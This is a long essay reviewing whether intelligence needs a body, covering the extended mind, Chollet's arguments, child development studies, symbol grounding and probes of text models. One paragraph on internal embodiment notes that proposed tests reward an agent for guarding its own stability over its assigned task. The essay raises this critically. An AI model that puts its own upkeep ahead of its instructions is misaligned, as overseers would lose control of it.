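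Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. A thing can interact closely with another without being part of it, as nerve cells do when they make a muscle contract.

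In their view, the argument needs an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves content that does not depend on social convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" have meaning only because people agree on how to use them, while a thought about a tree has meaning without any such agreement. They add that brains process information by different principles from notebooks or DVD players, and give the psychological laws of memory as an example. They present this as an empirical claim that could be false, and they admit that psychology has no established theory of what cognition is. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark replied that their objections do not undermine the case for the extended mind.

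The charge of fallacy seems unfair to the original argument, which relies on more than coupling. A stone that Otto always carried and trusted would not give him an address, so it would fail at step 3. The point about different principles is harder to answer, because it challenges step 2. Human memories fade and blend, but a notebook entry stays the same until someone changes it. This difference doesn't matter for explaining why Otto walked to 53rd Street, but it does matter to a psychologist who wants to predict his mistakes. Whether "belief" belongs to the first kind of explanation or the second is partly a decision about how to use the word.

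Neither answer supports the strongest constitutive claim. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a notebook can be part of a mind, but Inga remembers without one. Their argument also assumes that the function of a process matters more than its location, which makes it hard to maintain that thinking needs a biological body. The memory files of Ma and Narayanan's internet agent could meet the conditions Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa's account might exclude such an agent, depending on whether symbols inside a machine can have meaning without human convention.

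### The coping argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that people get by in the world in a way that no computer could. Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, restates their reasoning in steps:

1. Some complex systems are impossible to model on a computer accurately enough for the predictions to be reliable.
2. People cope in a world full of such systems.
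3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by accurately modelling some of these systems.
4. Brains are therefore not computers.

The first step relies on systems in which a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later, as in the weather. Landgrebe and Smith think people cope with such systems by "dynamical coupling", a continuous mutual adjustment between a person and the surroundings. A standard example is the governor on a steam engine. Its weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve and keeps the speed steady without any calculation. If intelligence is this kind of adjustment, a brain on its own has nothing to adjust to.

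Simon accepts the first step for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" has two possible meanings. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the complex systems, step 2 is false, because people do not cope that well, as storms and financial crashes regularly show. If it means anything less, step 3 is false, because a computer can also get by with rough models and useful calculations.

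Brooks's robots strengthen Simon's second point. The robot Herbert had digital processors and no model of how office workers move, but it still fetched cans from among them. A computer connected to sensors and motors can therefore make continuous adjustments too, so coupling and computation are compatible.

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is that no computer can emulate a brain, because the brain is one of the systems that no computer can model. Simon again distinguishes two meanings, this time of "emulate". The first is to copy a particular brain so exactly that the copy goes through the same states. This may be impossible, but brains can be computers even if it is. The second is to produce another system of the same type, which is less demanding, and the impossibility of exact prediction does not rule it out. Simon's replies do not prove that the brain is a computer, but they remove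 these two reasons for thinking that it is not.

### The vat, the radio and Stephen Hawking

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that today's large language models already have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues give three examples to answer the objection that the models have no bodies. People would attribute intelligence to a bodiless alien that communicated only by radio, and to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, dealt with the world mainly through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence", and that people demand a body only when they are judging AI. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, makes the related point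 that human abilities are limited, since an octopus can control its eight arms independently and people cannot.

In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner called the charge of bias unfair, arguing that no serious expert requires a human body and that many consider some molluscs intelligent. Conner thought people who ask for a body usually want a system that receives feedback from its environment and adapts to it. Conner also objected that the alien and the brain in the vat are examples of intelligence but may not be examples of general intelligence, and that Hawking had a body and set his own goals.

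Hawking's case is the most informative of the three because it is real. He continued to do physics after losing nearly all voluntary movement, so not all thinking requires the body to move at the same time. But he could still see, hear and feel, and he had learned to walk, write and handle objects before he became ill. His life is evidence that a mind can work without most movement, but not that it can work without a body.

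The vat example's implications depend on what the laboratory sends to the brain. If a computer detects the brain's attempts to move and returns the sensations that would follow, the brain has a simulated body in a simulated environment, and the example suggests only that a physical body is unnecessary. If the brain receives nothing, or signals that its activity never affects, the example would count against every version of the constitutive claim. But nobody knows how long such a brain would continue to think coherently.

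The radio example is about how people recognise intelligence. Listeners could be confident that an alien was intelligent without knowing anything about its body, just as they could without knowing anything about its diet. It doesn't follow that the alien could think without a body. Chen and colleagues stipulate that it has no body, but this assumes that a bodiless thinker is possible, which is the point in dispute.

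The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, thought that answers alone are poor evidence of intelligence. A system could converse perfectly and understand nothing if it looked up its replies in an enormous table that listed a suitable one for every possible message. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so it can't explain how any actual system works, but Maudlin used it only to show that correct output and intelligence are different things. When people judge that someone is intelligent, they also use what they know about where the answers come from. Maudlin would trust an inference from answers to intelligence more for an alien than for a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as humans did.

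Daniel Story raised a different problem. Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They call it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve the body, although their own definition is already based on humans. If controlling a body is a core human cognitive ability, the radio alien may be highly intelligent but does not meet the definition.

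Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, or that moving a hand is not a cognitive task. The second answer is difficult to apply to a surgeon or a carpenter, whose judgement and movement are hard to separate. As the definitional claim implies, whether a system qualifies depends on the list of tasks. A system without a body can qualify if the list contains only conversations and written problems, but it needs at least a body to control if the list includes repairing a roof.

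Conner's demand for feedback is easier to meet, and Ma and Narayanan's internet agent would meet it without a body. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), the neuroscientist Juan Alvaro Gallego says part of him believes that human-like general intelligence needs a physical body, but he also thinks that goals and something to interact with might suffice in a realistic enough digital world.

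### Internal embodiment

Despite his paralysis, Hawking still had the inner workings of a body, such as hunger and temperature regulation. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) call this side of having a body internal embodiment and consider it neglected. They distinguish it from external embodiment, which is interaction with the world and which robots have. Internal embodiment means continuously tracking one's own internal state. In animals, it includes sensing the organs and keeping variables such as blood sugar and water within safe limits (homeostasis).

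Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from inside the body differ in kind from sights and sounds, because an animal dies if its internal variables go too far out of range. These signals give memories their emotional weight and influence what a person recalls. The researchers also think people understand one another partly by relating other people's movements and feelings to their own bodies. Language models that handle images can describe hunger, but have no lasting internal condition that they must keep stable.

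Most of the evidence about performance comes from vision. A point-light display shows about a dozen dots at the joints of an otherwise invisible person, and people immediately see a human figure. Google's Gemini 2.0 mistook one such image for a constellation. Later versions recognised the upright figure, but when it was turned by 20 degrees, none of the models in the demonstration recognised it, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kadambi and colleagues also cite poor results on tests of spatial reasoning and of what people can do with objects.

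These failures were real, but the explanation for them is conjecture. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that all existing tests concern external embodiment, and that nobody had yet given such models internal embodiment in the biological sense. They also expect more training and better designs to fix many of the failures, and Gemini improved on upright figures without any simulated bodily need such as hunger. They attribute the human ability to read these dots to long experience of moving one's own body, yet they note that newborns, who have had very little such experience, can do it too.

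Some support comes from much simpler systems. Kadambi and colleagues cite a simulation in which artificial agents helped each other only when one agent's internal state affected the other's. In other work, image-recognition networks became more efficient when they also had to predict their own internal activity. Neither result shows that a large language model would reason better if it had an energy level to maintain. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they have such a variable. Kadambi and colleagues propose suitable tasks, in which an agent's energy or temperature changes over time and the agent must sometimes choose to rest or look for food.

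The argument about safety is also untested. *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), which reports on the version of the paper published in the journal *Neuron*, quotes Kadambi as saying that AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". The researchers expect a system with something to lose to be more careful and considerate of others. But in their proposed tests, an agent does well if it protects its internal stability even when this conflicts with its assigned task. An AI that puts its own upkeep ahead of its instructions could be harder to control.

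McNulty also reports that the researchers think it would be enough for AI to simulate what internal states do for human reasoning and behaviour, without copying human neurobiology. On that view, a program with no physical body could have internal embodiment if it had variables of its own to regulate and its choices affected them.

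## Whether a mind needs a particular body and upbringing to develop

Hawking fell ill only as an adult, so his case doesn't settle whether a mind needs a particular body and upbringing to develop. His mind may still have needed a healthy body and other people to form.

### The octopus and the feral child

Chollet's essay argues for the claim in two ways. One is a thought experiment, in a passage that *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017) reprints, about a newly made human brain that wakes up in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

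1. A human baby's brain comes with reflexes and learning templates for a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head.
2. The brain needs these to start taking control of its body.
3. They do not fit the body of an octopus.
4. A human baby's brain in an octopus would therefore most likely fail to control its body, and would soon die.
5. Human intelligence is therefore specialised for human life and is not general.

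The other argument starts from feral children, who are said to have grown up in the wild:

1. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and cannot acquire language or human behaviour when they return.
2. They started life with ordinary human brains.
3. An ordinary human brain is therefore not enough for human intelligence, which also takes a human upbringing.

Chollet concluded that improving an agent's brain alone cannot keep raising the agent's intelligence, just as speeding up the conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output.

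The two arguments rest on opposite explanations. In the octopus argument, a human brain in an octopus's body would die because too much is built into it to cope with a strange body. In the feral-child argument, the child fails because too little is built in to cope without teachers. Both could be true of different abilities. But an engineer who believed the octopus argument would change what a machine starts with, while one who believed the feral-child argument would change what it learns from.

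The thought experiment also doesn't say whether the surgeon leaves the nerve cells in the octopus's arms. About two thirds of an octopus's nerve cells are there, and they work out much of a reaching movement without the brain. If they stayed, the human brain would only have to learn to send rough commands, but otherwise it would have to work out the details of each movement itself, which no octopus brain does.

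There is decent evidence that babies start with some built-in structure. When a block hides the middle of a rod and the two visible ends move together, young infants appear to see one rod. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) judged that the evidence fits a mechanism that infants do not have to learn. This does not show whether such a start prevents a brain from learning something different. Researchers have studied that question indirectly, by changing what young animals and people see, who looks after them, and what their bodies can do.

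### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day on a carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. Its partner rode in a small gondola on the other end of the same bar, so it passed through the same scene at the same speed without walking. Held and Hein then put each kitten on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

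Held and Hein concluded that a kitten must move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight. In a follow-up, each kitten walked with one eye open and was carried with only the other open. It then passed the cliff test using the first eye and failed it using the second, which rules out timidity or weakness as the reason carried kittens failed.

However, after two days of running about in a lit room, the passengers passed the tests too. Other laboratories also had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988, Richard Walk and his colleagues asked whether the passengers had just stopped paying attention. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see depth, while kittens that had similar light but nothing to interest them did not. This suggests that kittens can learn to judge depth without walking, and so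 need much less than Held and Hein proposed. The experiment does not show that an animal could learn to see with no action at all, because all of these kittens could move their heads.

### Sight that arrives late

In 1688, the Irish writer William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if they became able to see. For a long time hardly anyone could test this properly, because doctors in rich countries treat curable blindness in infancy. In India, though, many children with cataracts never saw a surgeon. Project Prakash, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has looked for such children since 2005 and given sight to more than 500, according to *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery*.

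Held and other researchers from the project tested five of the children, aged 8 to 17, within two days of an operation. Each child felt or saw a toy block and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98 percent of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92 percent when they saw both. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they were right 58 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. So the answer to Molyneux's question seems to be no. But three of the children did much better when they took the test again with new blocks, without any training in between. One of them retook it only five days after the first attempt.

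*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar timetable from Ethiopia. Four to six days after surgery, two boys who had been blind in both eyes from birth each matched touch to sight in nine trials out of ten. The boys also picked the odd one out from six geometric figures, such as a triangle among quadrilaterals, in 53 percent of trials, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Two girls who had lost the sight of one eye in an accident scored 38 percent. Four children are too few to compare the groups, but the boys had clearly learned some geometry without normal sight, much as people blind from birth learn facts about colour.

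Neither boy could combine the images from his two eyes to judge how far away a bead on a string was, though four of the five children with recent injuries could. This fits the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that cats and monkeys deprived of vision in their first months had abnormal visual processing for life. But the boys were tested within a week of surgery, which is too soon to tell whether their loss was permanent.

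Chicks do better on a version of Molyneux's question than children who gained sight after years of blindness. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in darkness and left them with either smooth or bumpy objects for 24 hours. In their first minutes of light, chicks that had felt smooth objects approached a smooth-looking one more than chicks that had felt bumpy ones did. They had never seen and felt anything at the same time, so at least some brains connect the two senses without learning how. Texture is easier to match than shape, though, and blindness may have damaged a connection the children once had.

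In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky suggested that this sort of dependence arises because a species tends to acquire genes that rely on whatever has been present in every generation. Light reached nearly every human baby, so there was no selection pressure for a visual system that could develop without it. If one ancestral child in ten had grown up in total darkness, he thought, the eye might have evolved to send the brain made-up shapes to practise on. Something similar does happen in many mammals before their eyes first open, when waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and help to organise the brain's visual connections.

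He argues that needing input to develop an ability does not show that the environment stores the ability. A seed needs water to become an oak, but the water contains no plan of an oak. So even if children fail to develop an ability without X, it doesn't follow that the ability comes from X. This does not establish how much of any particular ability does come from outside, and the share must vary. Light could contain hardly any of the machinery for seeing depth, but all the words of Spanish are in other people's speech. The evolutionary point does not settle the share for reasoning and science, which matter most to Chollet's argument.

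### Children without care

Stories of feral children are poor evidence because many are probably untrue, and the true ones don't show what caused the child's difficulties. The French surgeon Serge Aroles spent four years checking archives for every reported case between 1304 and 1954 and accepted only one. The story of the most famous wolf-children, Amala and Kamala of Bengal, depends on the testimony of the clergyman who ran their orphanage, and Aroles called it a hoax.

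The case Chollet accepted gives his argument little support. Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc lived wild in the forests of France from the age of 9 to 19, and then learned to read and write. Some scholars doubt parts of her story, but if it is accurate, ten years of isolation did not erase what she had gained from growing up among people until she was nine.

Victor of Aveyron, whom villagers caught in 1800 when he was about 12, learned very little speech in five years of teaching by the physician Jean Itard. But nobody knows what he was like before he went into the woods, and his parents may have abandoned him because he was already disabled. Genie, a girl in California, spent most of her first 13 years tied up in a locked room. She learned many words afterwards but never mastered ordinary grammar. Her father had also beaten and half starved her, so isolation was only one possible cause of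 harm.

Much better evidence came from Romania, where tens of thousands of children lived in orphanages with few staff and little affection. In 2001, American researchers and Romanian colleagues began a trial with 136 of these children, who were about 21 months old on average. They excluded children with genetic syndromes and other serious medical conditions, then drew slips from a hat to decide who would go to foster families that the project had recruited and paid. The others received the usual care.

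Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 people at age 18 who had lived in Romanian institutions as young children. The average IQ was 73.5 in the group assigned to foster care and 64.7 in the group that was not. After adjustment, the difference was nine points, with a margin of error of about eight either way. A comparison group of Romanian children who had never lived in an institution averaged 94.8.

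The children were assigned to foster families at random, so the nine-point difference is an effect of the care, not of differences between the children. It probably understates that effect, because all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had also moved to a family by age 18, and more than half of the foster children had left their first foster home. The much larger gap between institutional children and the comparison group is harder to interpret, because their mothers' health and diet during pregnancy may also have differed.

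Humphreys and colleagues also found that a child's secure attachment to a caregiver at three and a half accounted statistically for 71 percent of the effect. They detected no contribution from height, weight or head size. This makes affection a more likely explanation than nutrition, though they say they cannot rule out nutrition or schooling.

Timing seems to matter too. Each extra month before a child moved to a foster family was correlated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes a threshold rather than a gradual decline among Romanian children adopted by British families. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while those who had spent longer had more problems at every age. Nobody randomised the date of adoption, so both patterns may be consistent with the same underlying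 damage.

These results support a moderate version of Chollet's premise. Neglect in the first years greatly lowers intelligence, and later care reverses only part of the loss. But most of the neglected children still learned to talk and could take an IQ test, so they were far from "effectively animals", his description of feral children. Because they had also heard language every day, the Romanian trial cannot show what happens to a child who has company but no language to learn.

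### A language that nobody taught

Something close to that experiment happened in Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up among hearing people who did not sign, and each family used its own gestures. In 1977, a school in Managua brought about 50 deaf children together, and within a few years several hundred attended it and a second school. Teachers tried to teach them Spanish by lip-reading, with little success. The children combined their gestures into a common system in the playground and on the buses, and younger children who arrived later turned it into a full language.

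The psychologist Ann Senghas and her colleagues observed part of this change in a 2004 experiment. They asked signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who described the scene in Spanish gestured with one movement that went round and down at the same time, and the oldest signers mostly did the same. Those who had joined later tended to make one sign for rolling and then another for going down, which is how spoken languages usually divide up an event. Signers can combine separate signs in new ways. These younger children had mostly learned from the older ones, so they had added a structure that nobody had shown them.

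The children received only fragments and made a grammar, which is a serious problem for the view that culture holds human intelligence and passes it to each child. It is consistent with the view that children need company. The gestures of a single deaf child in a hearing family never grew into a language of this kind, and people who first met other signers as adults generally did not become fluent. The children seem to have needed early contact with others who wanted to communicate, rather than a finished language to copy.

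### Learning to use a different body

Researchers can alter people's bodies more easily than their upbringing, at least in adults. In the 1890s, the American psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down, and after about a week he could get around without much trouble. Volunteers in Innsbruck later learned to ride bicycles in goggles that inverted or reversed the scene. Some said the world eventually looked the right way up again, but more recent volunteers reported that everything still looked upside down even after they had recovered their skills.

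The designer Dani Clode and the neuroscientist Tamar Makin have given people an extra thumb, a flexible robotic digit worn beside the little finger and controlled by pressing on sensors under the big toes. In a 2021 study, 20 people wore it for five days and learned to carry several glasses in one hand or build a tower while doing sums. Clode, Makin and their colleagues later tested it with nearly 600 visitors at a science exhibition, the youngest aged 3, and 98 percent of them moved objects with it in the first minute.

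Yudkowsky used coin flips to distinguish two ways a brain could be specialised for its body. It could be like a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73 percent, or like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73 percent but updates with each flip. If the coin then comes up heads only 7 percent of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule falls to 13 percent after a thousand more flips and below 8 percent after ten thousand. The thumb and the goggles suggest that the adult human brain is more like Laplace's rule, in that it starts with strong expectations but gives them up as evidence accumulates.

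He also thought the octopus experiment tested the brain unfairly. He argued that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot because they would use their whole intelligence, not just the part of the brain that controls muscles. People already drive cars and fly aeroplanes. This is surely right about adults, but a pilot has already lived in a human body for decades, and the engineer who designed the console has already simplified the problem. The reply shows that a developed mind can learn to control a new body, but it doesn't answer Chollet's question of whether a mind could develop in one.

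In other experiments, however, Held had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around corrected their sense of direction, but those who rode in a wheelchair did not, even when they steered it themselves. The result is not firm, because other laboratories found that people could adapt when they were moved passively or did not move at all. If it holds, practice at a console may teach a person little beyond how to use that console.

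Children with unusual bodies provide more direct evidence on Chollet's question. Around 1960, the drug thalidomide caused thousands of babies to be born with very short arms or none. Their brains presumably had the usual preparation for hands that grab. Most of these children grew up with ordinary intelligence, and many learned to eat and write with their feet. They still had human eyes, faces and families, so nobody can confidently extend the result to an octopus. But it does show that a young brain can develop ordinary intelligence without some of the body parts on Chollet's list.

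### What carries over to machines

The Ethiopian boys could not use their two eyes together to judge distance. A machine with two cameras can calculate distance with the formula Z = fB/d, where Z is the distance to an object, f is the cameras' focal length, B is the distance between the cameras and d is how far the object shifts between the two images. An object that shifts half as much is twice as far away. The machine needs some way of matching points in the two images, but it does not need a period of early development. A programmer can sometimes quickly write down an ability that a human brain acquires only through early experience.

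The fact that children need something does not show that machines need it. Human brains evolved to rely on light, touch and affection because our ancestors always had them, and a neural network has no such ancestors. The findings about kittens and orphans are therefore not evidence that an AI must have a body or a family, or that it can do without a substitute. Somebody has to program in the formula for a task or provide data from which the machine can work it out, and nobody knows the formula for most of what people do.

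Alessandro Achille and his colleagues simulated a cataract by training image-recognition networks on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the switch came late, the networks never caught up with others that had been trained on sharp pictures from the beginning. The order of experience can therefore matter for a machine too, although a network, unlike a child, can be retrained from scratch.

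Yudkowsky replied that requiring some experience need not mean requiring a lot, and gave the example of an AI that takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body. The human and animal findings fit his reply, because the amount of experience needed varies enormously. Visitors learned to use the extra thumb in a minute and the kittens recovered in two days, but many of the Romanian children had not caught up after sixteen years. His reply gives no way to predict how much experience a new ability will need.

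AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. A machine can gain experience this quickly only when a computer can simulate the activity much faster than it happens. This might be possible for experience in an octopus's body, if the simulation of water and soft arms were good enough, but it would not be possible for caring for a small child, because no one can simulate the child.

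Where the experience does have to be slow, machines still have an advantage, because developers can copy a trained network in minutes. Every human child has to grow up separately, and a Romanian orphan gained nothing from other people's good childhoods. If an ability turned out to require ten years of patient upbringing in a robot body, only one robot would have to go through it, and every later machine that could run the copy would start with that ability.

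## Whether words can be understood without senses

Language models have learned mainly from text, which can describe a lemon but can't let them see or taste one. Researchers call the connection between words and the things they refer to "grounding". Some argue that a machine without it cannot understand anything it reads or writes.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone with no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each character would lead only to more characters. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how meaning could be intrinsic to a system of symbols, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad granted that scholars have deciphered dead languages from writing alone, but those scholars already spoke another language and had lived in the world.

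*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how many words a reader must learn some other way before definitions can supply the rest. The number depends on loops in the definitions. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader must already know one of the words to learn the other. To learn the whole dictionary, the reader must already know at least one word in every loop. In 2016, Harnad and other colleagues estimated that the smallest sufficient set is about 1 percent of a dictionary.

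Harnad thought people learn those words through their senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed that a person forms sensory images of things, reduces them to the features that separate one category from another, and attaches names to the results. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by sight can then learn "zebra" from a description. So even on Harnad's view, language can convey the meanings of nearly all words, and the dispute is about whether a learner must learn the other 1 percent through the senses.

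### The Chinese room

Harnad was building on an earlier thought experiment. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching characters by their shapes.
2. People pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's.
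3. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.
5. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

One objection, which Searle called the robot reply, was that a computer would understand words if it were inside a robot with a television camera and limbs. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises his point as the claim that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese".

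Even if Searle's argument is correct, it does not support the view that a machine needs a body, because it implies that a robot with a computer for a brain would understand no more than a text program does. Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and he allowed that some other material might have the same powers. He objected only to the idea that the right program is sufficient for a mind.

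Harnad tried to show that Searle's Chinese room argument works against text programs but fails against robots. Searle had considered the suggestion that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man inside does not. He replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. Harnad pointed out that the man could not take over the work of a robot's camera in this way, because a light sensor turns light into electrical signals, and following rules about characters can't do that. The man inside the robot is therefore only part of the system, and his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole robot understands nothing.

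This protects robots from the argument but doesn't show that they understand anything. The case against text programs is also weaker than Harnad believed. A man who has memorised the rulebook might be running a process that he has no access to, just as people have no access to the processing that lets them see. Searle replied that such a process would involve only rules about which squiggle follows which, but whether that rules out understanding is the point in dispute.

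### The octopus on the cable

The argument revived when language models began to write fluently. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

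The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply acceptably with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that sort of thing. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that no amount of it can teach the pairing. In another example, a model is trained on all the Java programs on the website GitHub, but its training data never includes a program being run. They think it would be unfair to ask this model what a new program will output, because nothing in its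 training showed what programs do.

The paper contains a claim about meaning and a prediction about performance, and the prediction has failed. Bender and Koller argued that problems such as the bear problem and simple addition were beyond any model trained only to predict text. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, one of its answers was "You're not going to get away with this!" They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never answered eight. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had described a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented the paper, was also trained only to predict text. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples, and when the writer Gwern Branwen gave it the bear problem that year, he got several sensible replies. Later models test the prediction less cleanly, because developers also train them on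 pictures and reward correct answers.

The prediction depended on the idea that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This would be true of a learner that could only memorise, but one that finds the rule for addition does not need a list of sums. Solomonoff's ideal learner would favour a short rule that fits the data.

Bender and Koller could say that real text contains more than form. They conceded that Java code on GitHub includes tests that specify a program's correct output, and the web also contains many sums with their answers. But if ordinary text includes this much evidence about what words and programs do, their argument applies to few real models.

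Success at a language task would not refute Bender and Koller's claim that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They suggested that if a system trained on unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on translations, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Part of their claim is plainly true. The octopus in their thought experiment, which knows language only from intercepted messages, could not tell which of two objects lowered into the sea was a coconut and which was a mango, however well it wrote about both. But it could learn the difference from a few labelled examples. For that it needs a source of information besides text, such as a camera, but it doesn't need a body.

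### What blind people know about colour

People who are born blind learn about colour almost entirely from language. The philosopher John Locke thought they could never understand it. He supposed that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think that yellow was a texture.

Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this view. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar verbs were in meaning, using 2,041 pairs. Blind participants distinguished "stare" from "peek" by duration and intensity, and "flash" from "glow" by steadiness, as sighted participants did.

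A study of bananas, cars and other objects found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to know a particular object's colour. But they understood equally well that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). They also expected cars to vary more in colour. They could have picked this up from remarks about bananas and cars, so the researchers also invented objects from an imaginary island, according to Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021). Blind and sighted people made similar judgements about these too. Blind people had evidently learned how colour works in natural and manufactured things, as well as facts about the colours of particular objects.

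*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age even share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

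Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, found a clearer loss. They asked 20 blind people and a sighted group to sort 30 animals by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The table shows how closely the two groups' sortings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how consistently sighted people described each feature, with a higher score meaning they used the same words more often.

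| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues think blind people work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and wings, but can't tell whether a bear is white or brown just from knowing it is a bear.

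Kim and colleagues found that individual blind people made fewer fine distinctions between animals' sizes than sighted people did, although the two groups' averaged rankings were almost identical. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups judged elephants larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

These findings show how much language can replace sight, but not whether it can replace every sense. A blind person has still felt fur and warmth, and has learned what "large" means by walking around large things. To study a learner with no senses at all, researchers have to use machines.

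### Maps in text models

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games of the board game Othello. Each game was just a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers then trained a probe, a second small network that extracts information from the first one's internal activity. The probe identified whether each square was empty and, if not, whose disc was on it, with an error rate of about 2 percent.

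A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information. They changed the activity that represented a disc so that it represented the other player's disc. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It had therefore worked out the state of the board from the moves and was using it to make predictions.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for real geography in Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on text. They ran tens of thousands of place names through the models and fitted a simple formula to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. On places not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in position around the world. Writers mention places together when they are near each other or in the same country, and this is apparently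 enough to reconstruct a rough map.

Both results count against the idea that a model trained on text can only contain facts about text. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board. The geographical result also depended on the true coordinates of many cities, which Gurnee and Tegmark supplied. Without them, nothing shows how the model's internal map corresponds to the Earth.

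### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

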